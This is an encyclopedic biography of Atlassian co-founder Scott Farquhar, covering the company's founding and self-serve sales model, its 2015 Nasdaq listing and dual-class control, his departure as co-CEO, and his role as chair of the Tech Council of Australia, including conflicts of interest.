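# Scott Farquhar: from UNSW to Atlassian co-founder and Tech Council chair

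## From UNSW student to co-founder of Atlassian

Scott Farquhar (born 1979) is an Australian businessman who founded the software company Atlassian with Mike Cannon-Brookes, a friend from university. The Sydney-based company sells tools that teams use to plan and document their work. The best known are Jira, for tracking tasks and faults, and Confluence, for writing and sharing pages. More than 300,000 customers use its products, according to Atlassian's *Who we are*. Farquhar was co-CEO when the company listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in 2015, and he held the role until August 2024. Since March 2025 he has chaired the Tech Council of Australia (TCA), which lobbies for technology companies in Australia, including the local arms of foreign firms. He has since become a prominent voice in the country's debate over AI and copyright.

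### The degree and the email

Farquhar and Cannon-Brookes met in 1998 at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, when both were 18 and had won places in the same scholarship course, Business Information Technology. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Atlassian CEO Mike Cannon-Brookes About Atlassian and AI* (2025), Cannon-Brookes said the course was half computer science and half finance and economics, had about 30 students, and paid each of them $15,000 a year, tax-free. The money came through UNSW's Co-op Program, in which companies sponsor students and give them work placements during the degree. Speaking to a new intake two decades later, Farquhar praised the program for letting students "get their hands dirty" on real problems (UNSW, 2018).

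His own placement was duller. By Cannon-Brookes's account, Farquhar spent six months at a large corporation upgrading Windows on one computer after another. Cannon-Brookes catalogued a room full of routers for a network equipment maker. The placements gave both of them a fairly clear idea of the jobs they could expect. In 2001, towards the end of the course, Cannon-Brookes emailed some classmates to say that he did not want a real job and to suggest starting a company instead. Farquhar wrote back that he was in, and in the usual account he was the only one who did.

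Farquhar and Cannon-Brookes had no product planned, but they wanted to be earning at least a graduate salary by the end of their first year. Everyone knew what that salary was, because perhaps ten of their classmates had gone to IBM as consultants and another ten to PwC. Accounts of the founding usually put it at A$48,500, while Cannon-Brookes told Stratechery it was $47,600. The founders also wanted a workplace they would look forward to, where nobody had to wear a suit.

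Cannon-Brookes graduated from UNSW in 2002 and Farquhar in 2003, according to the university's *Top tech entrepreneurs appointed Adjunct Professors* (2014). Farquhar's biography in Atlassian's *Our people* lists his degree as a Bachelor of Science in Business Information Technology. The headline of a July 2010 profile in The Sydney Morning Herald wrongly called the pair university dropouts. Education Today's *Entrepreneurial Journeys Start Early at UNSW* (2022) instead describes them as launching the company straight after graduating, but Atlassian was already selling software in 2002, so Farquhar probably completed his degree while the business was running.

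### From support work to Jira

Farquhar and Cannon-Brookes started Atlassian as a third-party support service for companies using Orion, an application server made by the Swedish firm IronFlare, and similar servers, according to Spiria's *Atlassian, An Agile Company* (2016), a short history by a software consultancy. An application server runs other programs, in this case ones written in Java, and makes them available over a network. The company's name dates from this business and refers to Atlas, who holds up the sky in Greek myth, because the founders meant to support their customers in a similar way.

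It was a poor business. Customers paid US$350 to have their questions answered and called at all hours, and the founders could earn more only by answering more questions. Cannon-Brookes recalls that they gave it about six months.

Jira grew out of the chores this work created. Customers wrote in by email, and neither founder could see the other's inbox, so they wrote three tools for their own use: a knowledge base, a shared email archive, and a tracker for questions and faults. Such a tracker turns every request into a ticket with a priority and a status, so anyone on the team can see what is still open. The two had been using Bugzilla, a bug tracker from the browser company Netscape, and did not much like it. Stanford's *Atlassian*, a teaching page on the company, explains that they nicknamed it Gojira, the Japanese name for Godzilla, and dropped the first syllable when they built a replacement.

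Outsiders showed some interest in only one of the three tools, the tracker, and the founders then put all their effort into it. Similar programs already existed, and according to Spiria, the tracker's one real difference was that people could use it for things other than software bugs. But the founders could sell it repeatedly without redoing the work, which they couldn't do with support. Farquhar also saw a gap in the market. In a remark that the company reposted in Atlassian's *Newsweek Bulletin* (2007), he recalled that many free programs were terrible, while many commercial ones cost more than businesses could afford.

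Sources disagree about whether Atlassian was founded in 2001 or 2002. Spiria has the pair creating it in the summer of 2001. Atlassian's *Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2015), the draft prospectus it submitted to the American securities regulator, gives 2002 as the year of its Australian registration. Farquhar's lecture *A Start-Up Nation* (2014) also dates their start, in their bedrooms, to 2002. Atlassian's *Jira 1.1* (2002) announced version 1.1 of its tracker on 30 April 2002. If Cannon-Brookes is right about the six months of support work, and if most of it came before that release, the two were probably taking calls by late 2001. The email and perhaps the first jobs therefore belong to 2001, but 2002 is the better founding date because the registered company and its product date from that year.

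### A credit card in place of investors

Farquhar said in 2014 that he and Cannon-Brookes had no capital and started on a $10,000 credit card loan. In 2025, Cannon-Brookes thought they had each put in about $10,000. Their first employee was a British backpacker who walked in off the street and slept on Farquhar's couch for a month.

A start-up with bigger plans would normally have gone to venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies in the hope that a few will pay off hugely. But venture capitalists made few investments in 2001 and 2002, because technology shares had collapsed and they had lost money. The founders later called the period a nuclear winter for tech. Stanford says the founders found it nearly impossible to raise money, which suggests that they tried. But Cannon-Brookes, whose account is first-hand and more specific, told Stratechery that they did not pitch to anyone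 until 2010. He said investors in San Francisco were not funding even local companies, so two unknowns in Sydney had no chance.

That left customers as the only source of money, and for a while they brought in little. Jira first sold for a one-time payment of $800, with no limit on users or time. Cannon-Brookes remembers needing to sell one copy a week to survive, and treating a week with two sales as a week off.

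It is hard to say how quickly things improved, because the founders give very different figures for first-year sales. In a 2014 lecture, Farquhar put them at $18,000, which is 22 copies at most. In 2025, Cannon-Brookes thought the figure was about $800,000, or some 1,000 copies. The lower figure fits the stories of scraping by, while the higher one fits Cannon-Brookes's claim that they easily beat the graduate salary in year one. They may be counting different years. Atlassian's financial year ends in June, so a first "year" ending in June 2002 would have included only a few months of Jira sales. Both figures are recollections, and neither founder offered accounts to support them.

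The shortage of money also led Atlassian to start a second product, Confluence, in 2004, when the company was tiny and Jira was just taking off. Cannon-Brookes explains that a venture capitalist spreads risk over many companies, while he and Farquhar had everything in one program. With two products, the company could survive if one failed. It helped that Confluence, like Jira, began as an internal tool, and that customers who had one product had a reason to want the other.

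### Selling without a sales force

In the early 2000s, companies usually bought business software through a salesperson who negotiated the price. The software came on a CD, sometimes with a person to install it. Atlassian could not sell this way because its likely buyers were overseas and it had no money for travel or commissions. By Farquhar's count, it sold to customers in more than a dozen countries, including Slovenia and Puerto Rico, before it sold to anyone in Australia.

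Farquhar later set out the reasoning in Bessemer Venture Partners' *Atlassian Co-CEO Scott Farquhar on smart pricing and compassionate philanthropy*. To sell in every time zone, Atlassian had to let customers serve themselves, so the product had to be easy to download, try out and install. The price also had to be modest, because no salesperson would be there to talk anyone into spending six figures. He reckoned most employees could put up to $5,000 on a company card without asking their boss, so he kept the smallest package within that limit.

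Someone with a problem, often one engineer on one team, would find Atlassian's website, where the company published its prices and documentation. They could download the program and try it for free, without filling in forms or negotiating a contract. If it was useful, they paid online, though in the first years customers had to download an order form, write a card number on it and fax it to Sydney. Some people phoned first to check that the company was real.

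The order that convinced the founders came from American Airlines. According to a company history that Atlassian published for its twentieth anniversary, they arrived one morning in 2003 to find a fax on the floor with a card number and an order for $800. Neither of them had spoken to the airline.

After that, Jira spread largely by word of mouth rather than through a sales team. Engineers who liked it told people on other teams, who bought it too, and some engineers who changed jobs introduced it to their new employer's industry contacts and forums. Cannon-Brookes gives the example of the network company Cisco, where one man wanted to track issues for ten people and use eventually spread to hundreds of thousands of accounts. By 2015, Atlassian was telling prospective investors that its customers collectively spent seven times their initial purchase over five years, and that more than 97%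 of its transactions took place on its website.

Nobody was going to fly to London or Stockholm to fix an $800 installation, so customers had to be able to get Jira working on their own, and the founders spent much of their time on the installer and the manuals. If the program disappointed people during the trial, it earned nothing. The low price only made sense if the program was cheap to write and many people bought it. Free open-source code kept development cheap. Cannon-Brookes estimates that Atlassian's own code made up at most 5% of the early product, with the rest coming from libraries that other programmers had written and shared. The internet let Atlassian reach enough buyers.

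Farquhar kept testing how low the price could go. In one five-day campaign, Atlassian sold five-user subscriptions for $5 and gave the proceeds to charity. The campaign raised $100,000, and a competitor was convinced it was an attack on his business. Farquhar denied that intention but concluded that a very low entry price wins users whom a rival then cannot have, and who may pay for more later.

Atlassian spent its money on engineers rather than salespeople, and in the early days engineers were its entire staff. Farquhar argued that a company has to keep paying a salesperson to keep the revenue coming, whereas a good product goes on attracting customers even if the people who built it leave. This slightly overstates the case, since software needs upkeep and rivals catch up, but the company did spend this way for years. In the year to June 2015, it spent $140.9 million on research and development,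 or 44% of its revenue, and $68.0 million on marketing and sales, or 21%.

The second figure shows that Atlassian still put money into selling, even with "no sales force". Fortune (2014) wrote more carefully of "virtually no sales force" at a company with 35,000 customers. Atlassian had no sales representatives working to a quota, but it paid for marketing and a large support staff, and it relied on outside firms to resell and customise its products. It later hired salespeople, once some customers were spending enough to want a person to talk to. Cannon-Brookes told Stratechery that $20,000 a year used to be enough to prompt a conversation, and that the threshold is now somewhere between $50,000 and $100,000. Customers who spend less still buy much as American Airlines did, though no longer by fax.

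## The Nasdaq listing and the shared chief executive job

Atlassian first took money from an outside investor in 2010. That July, Atlassian (2010) announced that the American venture capital firm Accel Partners had paid US$60 million for a minority stake, and that Accel's Rich Wong would join the board. VentureBeat described the deal as a first round of funding, though Atlassian already had more than 225 employees and 20,000 customers, and said it had been profitable from the start.

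According to the announcement, the money would pay for expansion in Europe and Asia and for buying other companies, and would let employees sell some of their shares. In his 2014 interview with Fortune, Cannon-Brookes instead called the deal a secondary sale, in which an investor buys shares from existing shareholders, and said it was mostly about the founders. The sellers keep the proceeds of such a sale, so if he was right, little of the US$60 million can have gone into expansion. He said the company wanted Accel as a partner that could teach it about scale and growth.

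Atlassian arranged a second sale of existing shares in 2014, this time mostly for employees, at a valuation of US$3.3 billion. Cannon-Brookes said the sale was meant to bring in a partner who understood public markets. He and Farquhar were therefore preparing for a listing at least 20 months before it happened.

### A British parent company

In 2013, a Federal Court of Australia judge ordered Atlassian's Australian parent to call a shareholder meeting on a scheme of arrangement (*Atlassian Corporation Pty Limited, in the matter of Atlassian Corporation Pty Limited*, 2013). This procedure lets a company bind all its shareholders to a deal, such as swapping their shares for shares in a new parent, once enough of them vote for it and a court approves. The scheme was apparently the legal step behind the parent company's move to the United Kingdom in 2014.

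The move changed little about where people worked, and the business was still based in Sydney in October 2015. The draft prospectus from that month lists the company selling the shares as Atlassian Corporation Plc, a British company with a San Francisco telephone number and a London address care of a law firm.

The same draft shows how fast the business was growing. Atlassian reported these results:

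| Financial year | Revenue (US$ million) | Net income (US$ million) | Free cash flow (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 148.5 | 10.8 | 47.1 |
| 2014 | 215.1 | 19.0 | 65.0 |
| 2015 | 319.5 | 6.8 | 65.5 |

Revenue rose 45% in the second year and 49% in the third. Net income fell in the third year, but free cash flow, roughly the cash left after running costs and equipment, held steady. Atlassian had made a profit in each of its last ten financial years, which was unusual for a software company about to list.

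### The listing in December 2015

Atlassian first proposed a price of US$16.50 to US$18.50 a share, then raised the range to US$19 to US$20. On 9 December 2015 it settled on US$21 (Primack, 2015). The initial public offering of 22 million new shares raised US$462 million (Atlassian, 2015). After roughly US$30 million (6.5%) in banks' fees and other costs, the company received about US$431.8 million.

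Some existing shareholders also sold shares, having given the banks a 30-day option to buy up to 3.3 million at the offer price. The banks bought all of them, which brought the total to 25.3 million shares, as Atlassian (2015) announced when the offering closed on 15 December. The extra shares were worth US$69.3 million at the offer price, and the company received none of that money.

Atlassian's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 10 December under the symbol TEAM. They opened at US$27.48 and closed at US$27.78, 32% above the offer price.

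Because of that rise, reports give two values for Atlassian at its listing. Its roughly 209 million shares were worth US$4.4 billion at the US$21 that IPO investors paid Atlassian, and US$5.8 billion at the market's closing price that day. SiliconANGLE's *Shares in Australian SaaS firm Atlassian surge 32.29% on debut* (2015) gives both values, though its second figure is slightly lower, at US$5.74 billion. Associated Press' *Shares of Australian software maker Atlassian soar in IPO* (2015) gives only the US$5.8 billion.

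The first-day jump was better for investors who got shares at the offer price than for Atlassian, which had sold its 22 million new shares for about US$149 million less than they were worth at the close. A first-day jump also doesn't predict much. Clancy (2015), in *Atlassian Sizzles in Year's Last Tech IPO*, noted that the file storage company Box had risen 66% on its first day that January and was trading slightly below its offer price by December.

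Before trading began, the market analyst Evan Lucas told AFP (2015) that Atlassian's would be Australia's largest technology listing whatever happened. The founders had deliberately scheduled one of the company's quarterly hackathons, 24-hour contests in which teams build something new, to start in the middle of the listing. More than 1,000 of the 1,400 employees took part.

### How ten-vote shares keep the founders in control

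Atlassian used dual-class shares to avoid most of the loss of votes that normally comes with selling shares. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and holders can convert them one for one into Class A shares.

Suppose a company's founders hold 30 Class B shares and the public holds 70 Class A shares. The founders have 300 votes and the public has 70, so 30% of the shares carry 81% of the votes. If the founders convert 20 of their shares to Class A and sell them, their remaining 10 shares carry 100 votes, still more than the public's 90. They lose their majority only when their Class B shares fall below one-eleventh (about 9%) of the total.

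Farquhar and Cannon-Brookes are far from that point. Blarkad's *Atlassian Corp*, a list of ownership filings, shows that each reported 47,534,373 shares in February 2026. It lists each holding as 21.8%, but that is a percentage of one class of shares. Atlassian had 169.6 million Class A and 94.1 million Class B shares at the end of January, so each founder owned about 18% of the whole company.

Their share of the votes is much larger. The two holdings add up to almost exactly the number of Class B shares, so the founders probably own nearly all of that class. On that assumption, each has about 42% of the votes and together they have about 85%, which leaves about 15% for the other shareholders, who own 64% of the shares.

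Outside shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders while the two agree. But neither founder has a majority alone, so if they voted against each other, the outsiders' 15% would decide the result.

### Two people in one job

Farquhar and Cannon-Brookes ran the company as co-CEOs. Farquhar reportedly oversaw engineering and research, but the split cannot have been strict. He also explained Atlassian's pricing in interviews, and around the time of the listing he told Fortune how customer data would let the company automate more of its marketing, while Cannon-Brookes talked to Clancy about research and hackathons. The two shared a chief of staff and signed letters to shareholders jointly as "Mike and Scott".

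Cannon-Brookes was the better known of the pair, partly because of his campaigns on climate and energy. In 2017 he made a public bet with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, over how quickly the carmaker could deliver a large battery to South Australia. Former staff remember Farquhar as more absorbed in Atlassian itself, according to *Inside the Atlassian fallout between Mike Cannon-Brookes and Scott Farquhar*, a 2025 report by Williams and Stensholt in The Australian that relies mostly on unnamed sources.

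Cannon-Brookes said that what he had valued most about working with Farquhar was having someone to rely on when one of them was down. But with the job shared, people below them did not always know who had the final say. One of the newspaper's sources said there was "always some confusion about who was the main decision maker".

The company grew much larger under the two of them. In the first three months of 2024 it took in US$1,189 million, nearly four times its revenue for the whole 2015 financial year, and it had 11,902 employees. But it was no longer reliably profitable. Its operating profit for the quarter was US$18 million, about 1% of revenue, after a loss in the same quarter a year earlier.

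The largest change was in how customers got the software. In the early years they installed Jira and Confluence on their own machines, in an edition called Server. With the cloud version, Atlassian runs the software and customers pay a subscription to use it over the internet. In late 2020 the company announced that it would stop supporting Server, which meant pushing existing customers off a product that worked. Support ended in February 2024. In a letter to shareholders that April, Atlassian (2024) called itself a "cloud-majority company", with more paid user accounts in the cloud than on customers' own machines.

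The change was incomplete, because most of the customers who left Server at the end went to Data Center, an edition for large organisations that they still run themselves. Atlassian expected this and treated Data Center as an interim step, after which it would have to move the same customers again. It lost fewer of them than it had planned for, and Data Center revenue grew by 64% in the quarter.

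Atlassian also let its staff work remotely under a policy called Team Anywhere. Farquhar described Atlassian as the largest company in the world committed to remote work, and said in 2023 that he spent about four days a year in the office. Meanwhile, the company was building a huge new headquarters beside Sydney's Central station.

In 2022 the parent company moved again, this time from Britain to the United States. The business, run from Sydney, had had an Australian parent less than a decade earlier. Atlassian asked its shareholders to approve another scheme, under which a new company in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, would become the parent and take over the Nasdaq listing. The British company would become a private company, Atlassian Limited. The move kept the two classes of shares, and with them the founders' control.

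### The departure

On 25 April 2024 Atlassian announced that Farquhar would step down and that Cannon-Brookes would carry on as sole chief executive. In a public letter that Atlassian (2024) published the same day, Farquhar said he wanted time with his young family and planned to work on philanthropy, invest through his firm Skip Capital and mentor other technology chief executives. In its letter to shareholders, the company added that he would "help further the technology industry globally". His last day as co-CEO would be 31 August 2024, after which he would stay on the board and become a special adviser.

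In the letter, Farquhar wrote warmly of Cannon-Brookes, calling him "George Bernard Shaw's Unreasonable Man", a reference to the playwright's remark that all progress depends on people who try to adapt the world to themselves.

Investors had not expected the news, and the shares fell about 10% to a five-month low. Bloomberg News' *Atlassian Co-CEO Mike Farquhar Resigns, Leaving Mike Cannon-Brookes as Sole Chief* (2024), whose headline at first got Farquhar's first name wrong, quoted two analysts. Peter Weed of the research firm Bernstein wrote that many investors had long worried about losing the founders, and that "at least half that risk was realized". Sunil Rajgopal of Bloomberg Intelligence was also surprised, but thought the company was strong enough that its operations would not suffer.

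It is hard to say how much of the fall was about Farquhar, because Atlassian published its quarterly results at the same time. Revenue and profit beat analysts' estimates, but the company had added customers more slowly than expected. It also forecast revenue of US$1,120 million to US$1,135 million for the next quarter, less than in the quarter it had just reported. Either the slower customer growth or the forecast could have pushed the shares down without a change in leadership.

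### The report of a rift

A year after Farquhar left, Williams and Stensholt gave a much less friendly account. Their sources said the founders had at times stopped speaking to each other and had brought in a Silicon Valley counsellor to mediate, without success. Farquhar had grown annoyed at the time Cannon-Brookes spent on energy projects. People inside the company also disagreed about strategy. Some thought growth should come from products that sold themselves and from acquisitions such as the planning tool Trello, while others wanted Atlassian to build more new things itself.

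The sources said that investors preferred a single leader, and that Farquhar may have left to follow through on an ultimatum. They also mentioned a period of poor health, which they blamed partly on the strain of running a company across time zones.

When the newspaper asked the founders about the falling-out, neither would deny it on the record. People close to each of them played it down, saying the two had simply drifted apart. Farquhar had addressed the subject in an interview with the same newspaper earlier that year, saying Cannon-Brookes was "doing a great job" and that he would help when needed. He also suggested that two founders still getting along after 23 years would not make much of a headline.

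The two accounts are partly compatible. Farquhar could have wanted more time with his family and also been tired of his business partner, and a farewell letter would mention only the first. The strain in the relationship is fairly credible, since several people described it and neither founder denied it. The evidence for an ultimatum is much weaker, because even the newspaper says only that there may have been one. The claim about investors does not fit well with Weed's note, which described their fear of losing a founder, although different investors may have wanted different things.

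Williams and Stensholt reported that Farquhar and Cannon-Brookes still had equal shareholdings and voting rights in 2025, so Cannon-Brookes could not have won a shareholder vote against Farquhar without outside support. This complicates any account in which one founder simply defeated the other. Cannon-Brookes might still have prevailed with the board or senior staff, or Farquhar might have decided that he had had enough.

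### His seat and stake in late 2026

Farquhar remains a director. In October 2026, Atlassian listed him as one of ten board members, with Shona Brown as chair, and shareholders re-elected both founders on 1 December.

He is also still one of the two largest shareholders, although he has been selling a little. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Atlassian's CEO Keeps Buying the Stock, But Co-Founder Scott Farquhar Just Sold* that Farquhar sold 10,574 shares on 3 December for about US$1.49 million. The sale left 265,366 shares in a family investment partnership, a small part of what he owns. It was equivalent to about one in every 4,500 of the 47.5 million shares he reported in February.

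Cannon-Brookes bought 13,400 shares on each of 16 consecutive trading days, ending on the day of Farquhar's sale. Both men were using plans that fix trades in advance. Farquhar had adopted his in September and Cannon-Brookes his in August, so neither man's trades reflect a view of the company's prospects formed that week.

Atlassian's shares closed at US$136.45 on 4 December, six and a half times the 2015 offer price but well below their price a month earlier. They had fallen 16% on 6 November, even though quarterly revenue was up 24%, partly because of fears that AI will reduce demand for software priced per user, since fewer people may need a Jira account if AI does more of the work. Cannon-Brookes argues that the value lies in the record of past work that customers keep in Jira and Confluence. More than 87% of the company's large cloud customers now use its AI tool, Rovo. Farquhar no longer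 runs Atlassian, but he has a large financial interest in whether Cannon-Brookes is right.

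## Becoming chair of the Tech Council of Australia

Farquhar's work on public policy began nearly a decade before he became a prominent voice on AI. In March 2016, three months after Atlassian's listing, the Australian government appointed him to the board of Innovation and Science Australia, a new statutory body that advised it on research priorities and investment. *New appointments strengthen Innovation and Science Australia* (2016), a press release from the minister, Christopher Pyne, lists seven members besides the chair, including Maile Carnegie, who ran Google in Australia and New Zealand, and the venture capitalists Daniel Petre of AirTree and Paul Bassat of Square Peg. Google Australia, AirTree, Square Peg and Atlassian all became founding members of the TCA five years later, so some of the people behind it were already advising ministers in 2016.

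### The dispute over 457 visas

By 2017 Farquhar was arguing with the same government about immigration. The 457 visa let employers bring in skilled foreigners temporarily when they could not find staff locally. That April the government announced it would split the program into a two-year and a four-year visa, with a shorter list of eligible occupations and harder English tests. The two-year visa would offer no path to permanent residency.

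Farquhar gave a round of newspaper interviews in November 2017, just before the government was due to report on the changes. He said the government had "gone a long way towards damaging our reputation" as a place to work. A hostile MacroBusiness blog post, *IT billionaire preaches immigration class war from harbour mansion* (2017), quoted his remarks that month, although some biographies date them to 2018.

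He argued that growing technology companies need senior people who have done the job before, and that Australia had too few of them. If they came, they would train local staff. But they would hesitate to move, he said in an interview quoted by SmartCompany, if their families might like Australia but not be allowed to stay. He also wanted a separate visa for such people, according to ChannelNews' *Atlassian Chief Calls For New Visa Plan For Skilled Workers*. He argued that a foreign plumber or hairdresser fills one vacancy, while a highly skilled technology worker can help a company grow and create more jobs. The distinction is not that clear, since plumbers also take on apprentices, and it favoured the kind of worker Atlassian wanted.

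The IT commentator David Glance disagreed in The Conversation. He thought the industry had a mythical view of Silicon Valley, and pointed out that 90% of American software developers work elsewhere. Eloise Keating reported that Farquhar responded with details of what Atlassian spent on hiring and training Australians. He said hiring locally was "easier, quicker and cheaper", and that Atlassian had recruited more people from Europe than from the United States. The two were partly discussing different workers, because Glance was writing about developers in general and Farquhar was mostly worried about senior staff.

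When SmartCompany asked other start-ups, including the design software company Canva, most of the founders who answered also complained of a shortage of talent. Farquhar was the best known of a group of employers who wanted much the same thing from the government.

### How the Tech Council works

The TCA grew out of StartupAUS, a group that lobbied for start-ups. StartupAUS's chief executive, the former diplomat Alex McCauley, decided in 2020 that the industry needed a broader body, and spent about a year and a half bringing companies together. When the TCA launched in 2021, InnovationAus, a news site that covers technology policy, called McCauley the TCA's founder. Farquhar has also said "when we founded TCA", which is fair in a looser sense, because Atlassian was a founding member and he sat on the first board.

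The Tech Council of Australia's *About Us* lists 25 founding members. Most were Australian companies and investment firms, but Google, Microsoft and the payments company Stripe joined through their local arms. By February 2026 the council had more than 170 members. Its foreign members have included Adobe, eBay, IBM and Uber, according to Startup Daily's *Lobby group The Tech Council of Australia rearranges its chairs*. Apple and Amazon have also joined. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, became a member in late 2025, while Farquhar was chair.

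The TCA's constitution requires at least half of its member companies to be Australian. Critics had long complained that foreign multinationals dominated an older group, the Australian Information Industry Association, and McCauley wanted a clear Australian voice in the TCA. He suggested judging a company by where it started or has its global headquarters. The choice of test matters for Atlassian, which began in Sydney but has had an American parent company since 2022.

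The rule counts companies, so a start-up with ten employees offsets Microsoft. It does little to show who has the most influence or pays the most. In *Our Members*, the TCA words the requirement less strictly, telling applicants that it "seek[s] to maintain" a membership that is at least half Australian.

Members can vote on the TCA's position on key issues and help write its submissions to government. They do much of this in three subcommittees, which meet monthly and cover tax and investment, skills and migration, and regulation. According to the TCA's *Tech Council Membership*, a working group also shapes its AI policies. In principle, then, the chair argues for positions that the members have settled, though outsiders can't easily tell how often members follow a prominent chair instead.

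Some reports wrongly call Farquhar the TCA's chief executive. He is its chair, and leads the board that oversees the chief executive. The chief executive manages the staff and daily work and, under the original rules, also has a seat on the board. When Farquhar was appointed, the TCA said he would also lead its dealings with government and industry.

Most of the other directors must be the founder, chief executive or chair of a member company, or a partner in a venture capital firm. Farquhar qualified as a founder, so he did not need his job at Atlassian to stay on the board.

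The TCA also appoints independent directors, including former politicians from both major parties. In December 2025, Paul Fletcher, a former Liberal communications minister, and Jaala Pulford, a former Labor innovation minister in Victoria, replaced another Liberal and Labor pair. Farquhar said the appointments reflected the TCA's "bipartisan approach" (Startup Daily, *Robyn Denholm is stepping down from the Tech Council of Australia board*, 2025). The appointments also give the TCA contacts in government whichever party is in power.

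### The handover from Robyn Denholm

The first chair was Robyn Denholm, who also chairs Tesla. In March 2025 the TCA announced that Farquhar would succeed her at the end of the month. He had stepped down as Atlassian's co-CEO the previous August and had since been spending more time on the TCA and his investment fund, according to InnovationAus' *Scott Farquhar takes the chair at Tech Council of Australia*.

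By then it had become awkward for Denholm to chair both Tesla and the TCA. Donald Trump had returned to the White House with the backing of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and was threatening countries that taxed American technology companies. In February the TCA urged the Australian government to respond cautiously. People had been asking for weeks whether Denholm could keep chairing both organisations, according to Capital Brief's *Scott Farquhar to succeed Robyn Denholm as Tech Council of Australia chair*.

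The timing suggests this may have hastened the change, but Denholm stayed on the board for another eleven months, so the TCA probably did not think her position untenable. Replacing her with Farquhar, who had no post at Tesla, also solved only part of the problem, because the TCA still had large American members with a stake in how Australia taxed and regulated them.

Business News Australia's *Tech Council names Atlassian co-founder Scott Farquhar as new chair* carried his statement on taking the job, in which he saw "enormous potential" for the TCA to do more on digital infrastructure, consumer energy and emerging technology. Digital infrastructure includes data centres, which house the computers that run cloud services and AI. Consumer energy usually means equipment such as rooftop solar panels and home batteries. He did not mention AI by name, and he did not mention copyright, the issue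 that would soon bring him far more attention.

The TCA's chief executive at the time was Damian Kassabgi, who had taken over in 2024 after working at Afterpay, Uber and Google and in the Treasury, according to iTnews' *Former Afterpay, Uber exec lands at the TCA*. In October 2025 he announced that he would leave the following year to spend more time with his family. The TCA chose Kate Cornick to replace him. She had run LaunchVic, the Victorian government's agency for start-ups, for a decade, and had earlier been deputy chief of staff to a federal communications minister. She started in May 2026, according to CSIRO's *Dr Kate Cornick*, and Kassabgi became a special adviser to the board.

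The TCA had announced her appointment at its annual general meeting that February. IT Brief Australia's *Tech Council of Australia appoints new Chief Executive* (2026) named Farquhar as chair and reported that the meeting had confirmed him as a director for three more years. Katherine McConnell, the founder of the household energy company Brighte, took Denholm's seat. Farquhar's new term lets him stay on the board until early 2029, but it does not guarantee that he will remain chair. The latest date on which he is confirmed to have been chair is February 2026.

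### Skip Capital and Pledge 1%

Farquhar's investment fund, Skip Capital, invests private money in technology and infrastructure. He founded it with his wife, Kim Jackson, who runs it as chief executive and chief investment officer. Farquhar is also actively involved. At a technology conference in November 2024, he explained why the fund had recently bought four airports.

The purchase was part of what he called a barbell strategy, which combines very safe investments with very risky ones and avoids everything in between. Airports were among the safe investments. He expected new transparency laws to push Australia's large pension funds towards reliable infrastructure, which would presumably make such assets more valuable. AI topped his list of risky investments, according to Capital Brief's *Scott Farquhar's next chapter*. But he was wary of AI start-ups, because the next release of ChatGPT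 or Claude made many of them redundant.

Skip's technology investments include Canva, the workplace safety company SafetyCulture, the payments company Airwallex and the American design company Figma (Goh, *Ex-MA Financial investment banker Ron Levi joins Skip Capital*). Canva and SafetyCulture are founding members of the TCA. In August 2025, five months after Farquhar became chair, Skip joined a US$35 million funding round for Lorikeet, a Sydney company that sells AI customer service agents (Lorikeet, 2025).

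Skip Capital's infrastructure investments are more directly relevant to his work at the TCA. By December 2024, Skip's *Infrastructure and real assets* listed very large data centres, electricity networks and a business in distributed energy (generating or storing power close to where people use it). Three months later, Farquhar said the TCA could do more in digital infrastructure, consumer energy and emerging technology, all areas in which Skip had investments.

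When Farquhar argues for more data centres, he is arguing for an industry in which his own fund has money. That overlap does not prove that he chose the priorities to help the fund, because someone who expects data centres to be important might well both invest in them and urge the government to encourage them. The list also gives no amounts, so his gain from any particular policy could be large or trivial.

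Farquhar's charity work raises fewer questions of this kind. In 2014 he helped start Pledge 1%, which asks companies to give away 1% of their shares, profits, products or staff time. He was one of several founders, although Skip Capital calls him the founder. About 18,000 companies have pledged a total of $4.5 billion, according to the Skoll Foundation's *Scott Farquhar*. The movement has given him standing among company founders well beyond Australia, and he has no obvious financial stake in it.

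### Whose interests he represents

As chair, Farquhar speaks for the TCA's members, from small Australian start-ups to Google and OpenAI. He is also a director and one of the two largest shareholders of Atlassian, which is a TCA member and sells AI tools. He also has interests through Skip's holdings. On many subjects, such as skilled migration or tax breaks for research, all of these interests align.

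There is a good case that this is ordinary advocacy. Industries commonly form associations, and people expect the chair of one to argue for its members. The TCA publishes its members' names, and Skip has published a list of its infrastructure investments. McCauley defended the inclusion of global companies from the start, saying that the TCA was about Australia's technology sector, which "fundamentally" included both local and global firms. Global firms employ Australians and sell to Australian businesses, so an association without them would represent the industry poorly. It also makes sense for the chair to have built a large technology company, and almost anyone who has done that will own shares in one.

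SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinational companies, is more critical. Its *Australia* describes the TCA as one of several associations through which large technology companies repeat their own arguments against regulation. John Pane, who chairs the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, told SOMO that their influence works "like an octopus".

SOMO's best evidence concerns two TCA studies that Microsoft cited in submissions to the government. Microsoft used them to support its claim that AI could add up to 200,000 jobs and A$115 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030, but it helps to fund the TCA and had also paid for the research. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but a minister who heard them from both Microsoft and the TCA might have mistaken one source for two.

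The TCA replied to SOMO that it has "a broad and diverse membership" and wants regulation to support both safety and growth. Its membership is broad and diverse, but that does not address the complaint about who paid for the research. SOMO was writing about the TCA as a whole and did not accuse Farquhar of anything.

People also move easily between the TCA, its members and the government. Kate Pounder, its first chief executive, left in January 2024. OpenAI hired her in mid-2025 to handle policy in Australia, and joined the TCA later that year, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI becomes Tech Council member as it expands in Australia*. In late 2024 the government picked Denholm, then the TCA's chair, to lead a review of research and development, and put Cornick on the panel. The TCA campaigns for more spending in that area. Few people in Australia know this field well, so some overlap is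 probably unavoidable, but it gives the TCA a familiarity with decision-makers that its critics lack.

Anyone can look up the TCA's members, Atlassian's share register and Skip's investments, but these disclosures are scattered, and few people who hear Farquhar introduced as chair of the Tech Council will look them up. The simplest remedy would be for him to mention Skip's data centres whenever he calls for more to be built.

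The members' interests can also conflict, and copyright is the clearest example. In late 2025 the TCA was discussing with its members how AI companies could train on protected works while creators still got paid. Capital Brief's *Tech Council holds member talks on copyright to find path forward* described the TCA as caught between global technology giants and local members who had expressed support for the creative industries. By then Farquhar had taken a public position.

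## How he came to speak on AI policy, and what followed

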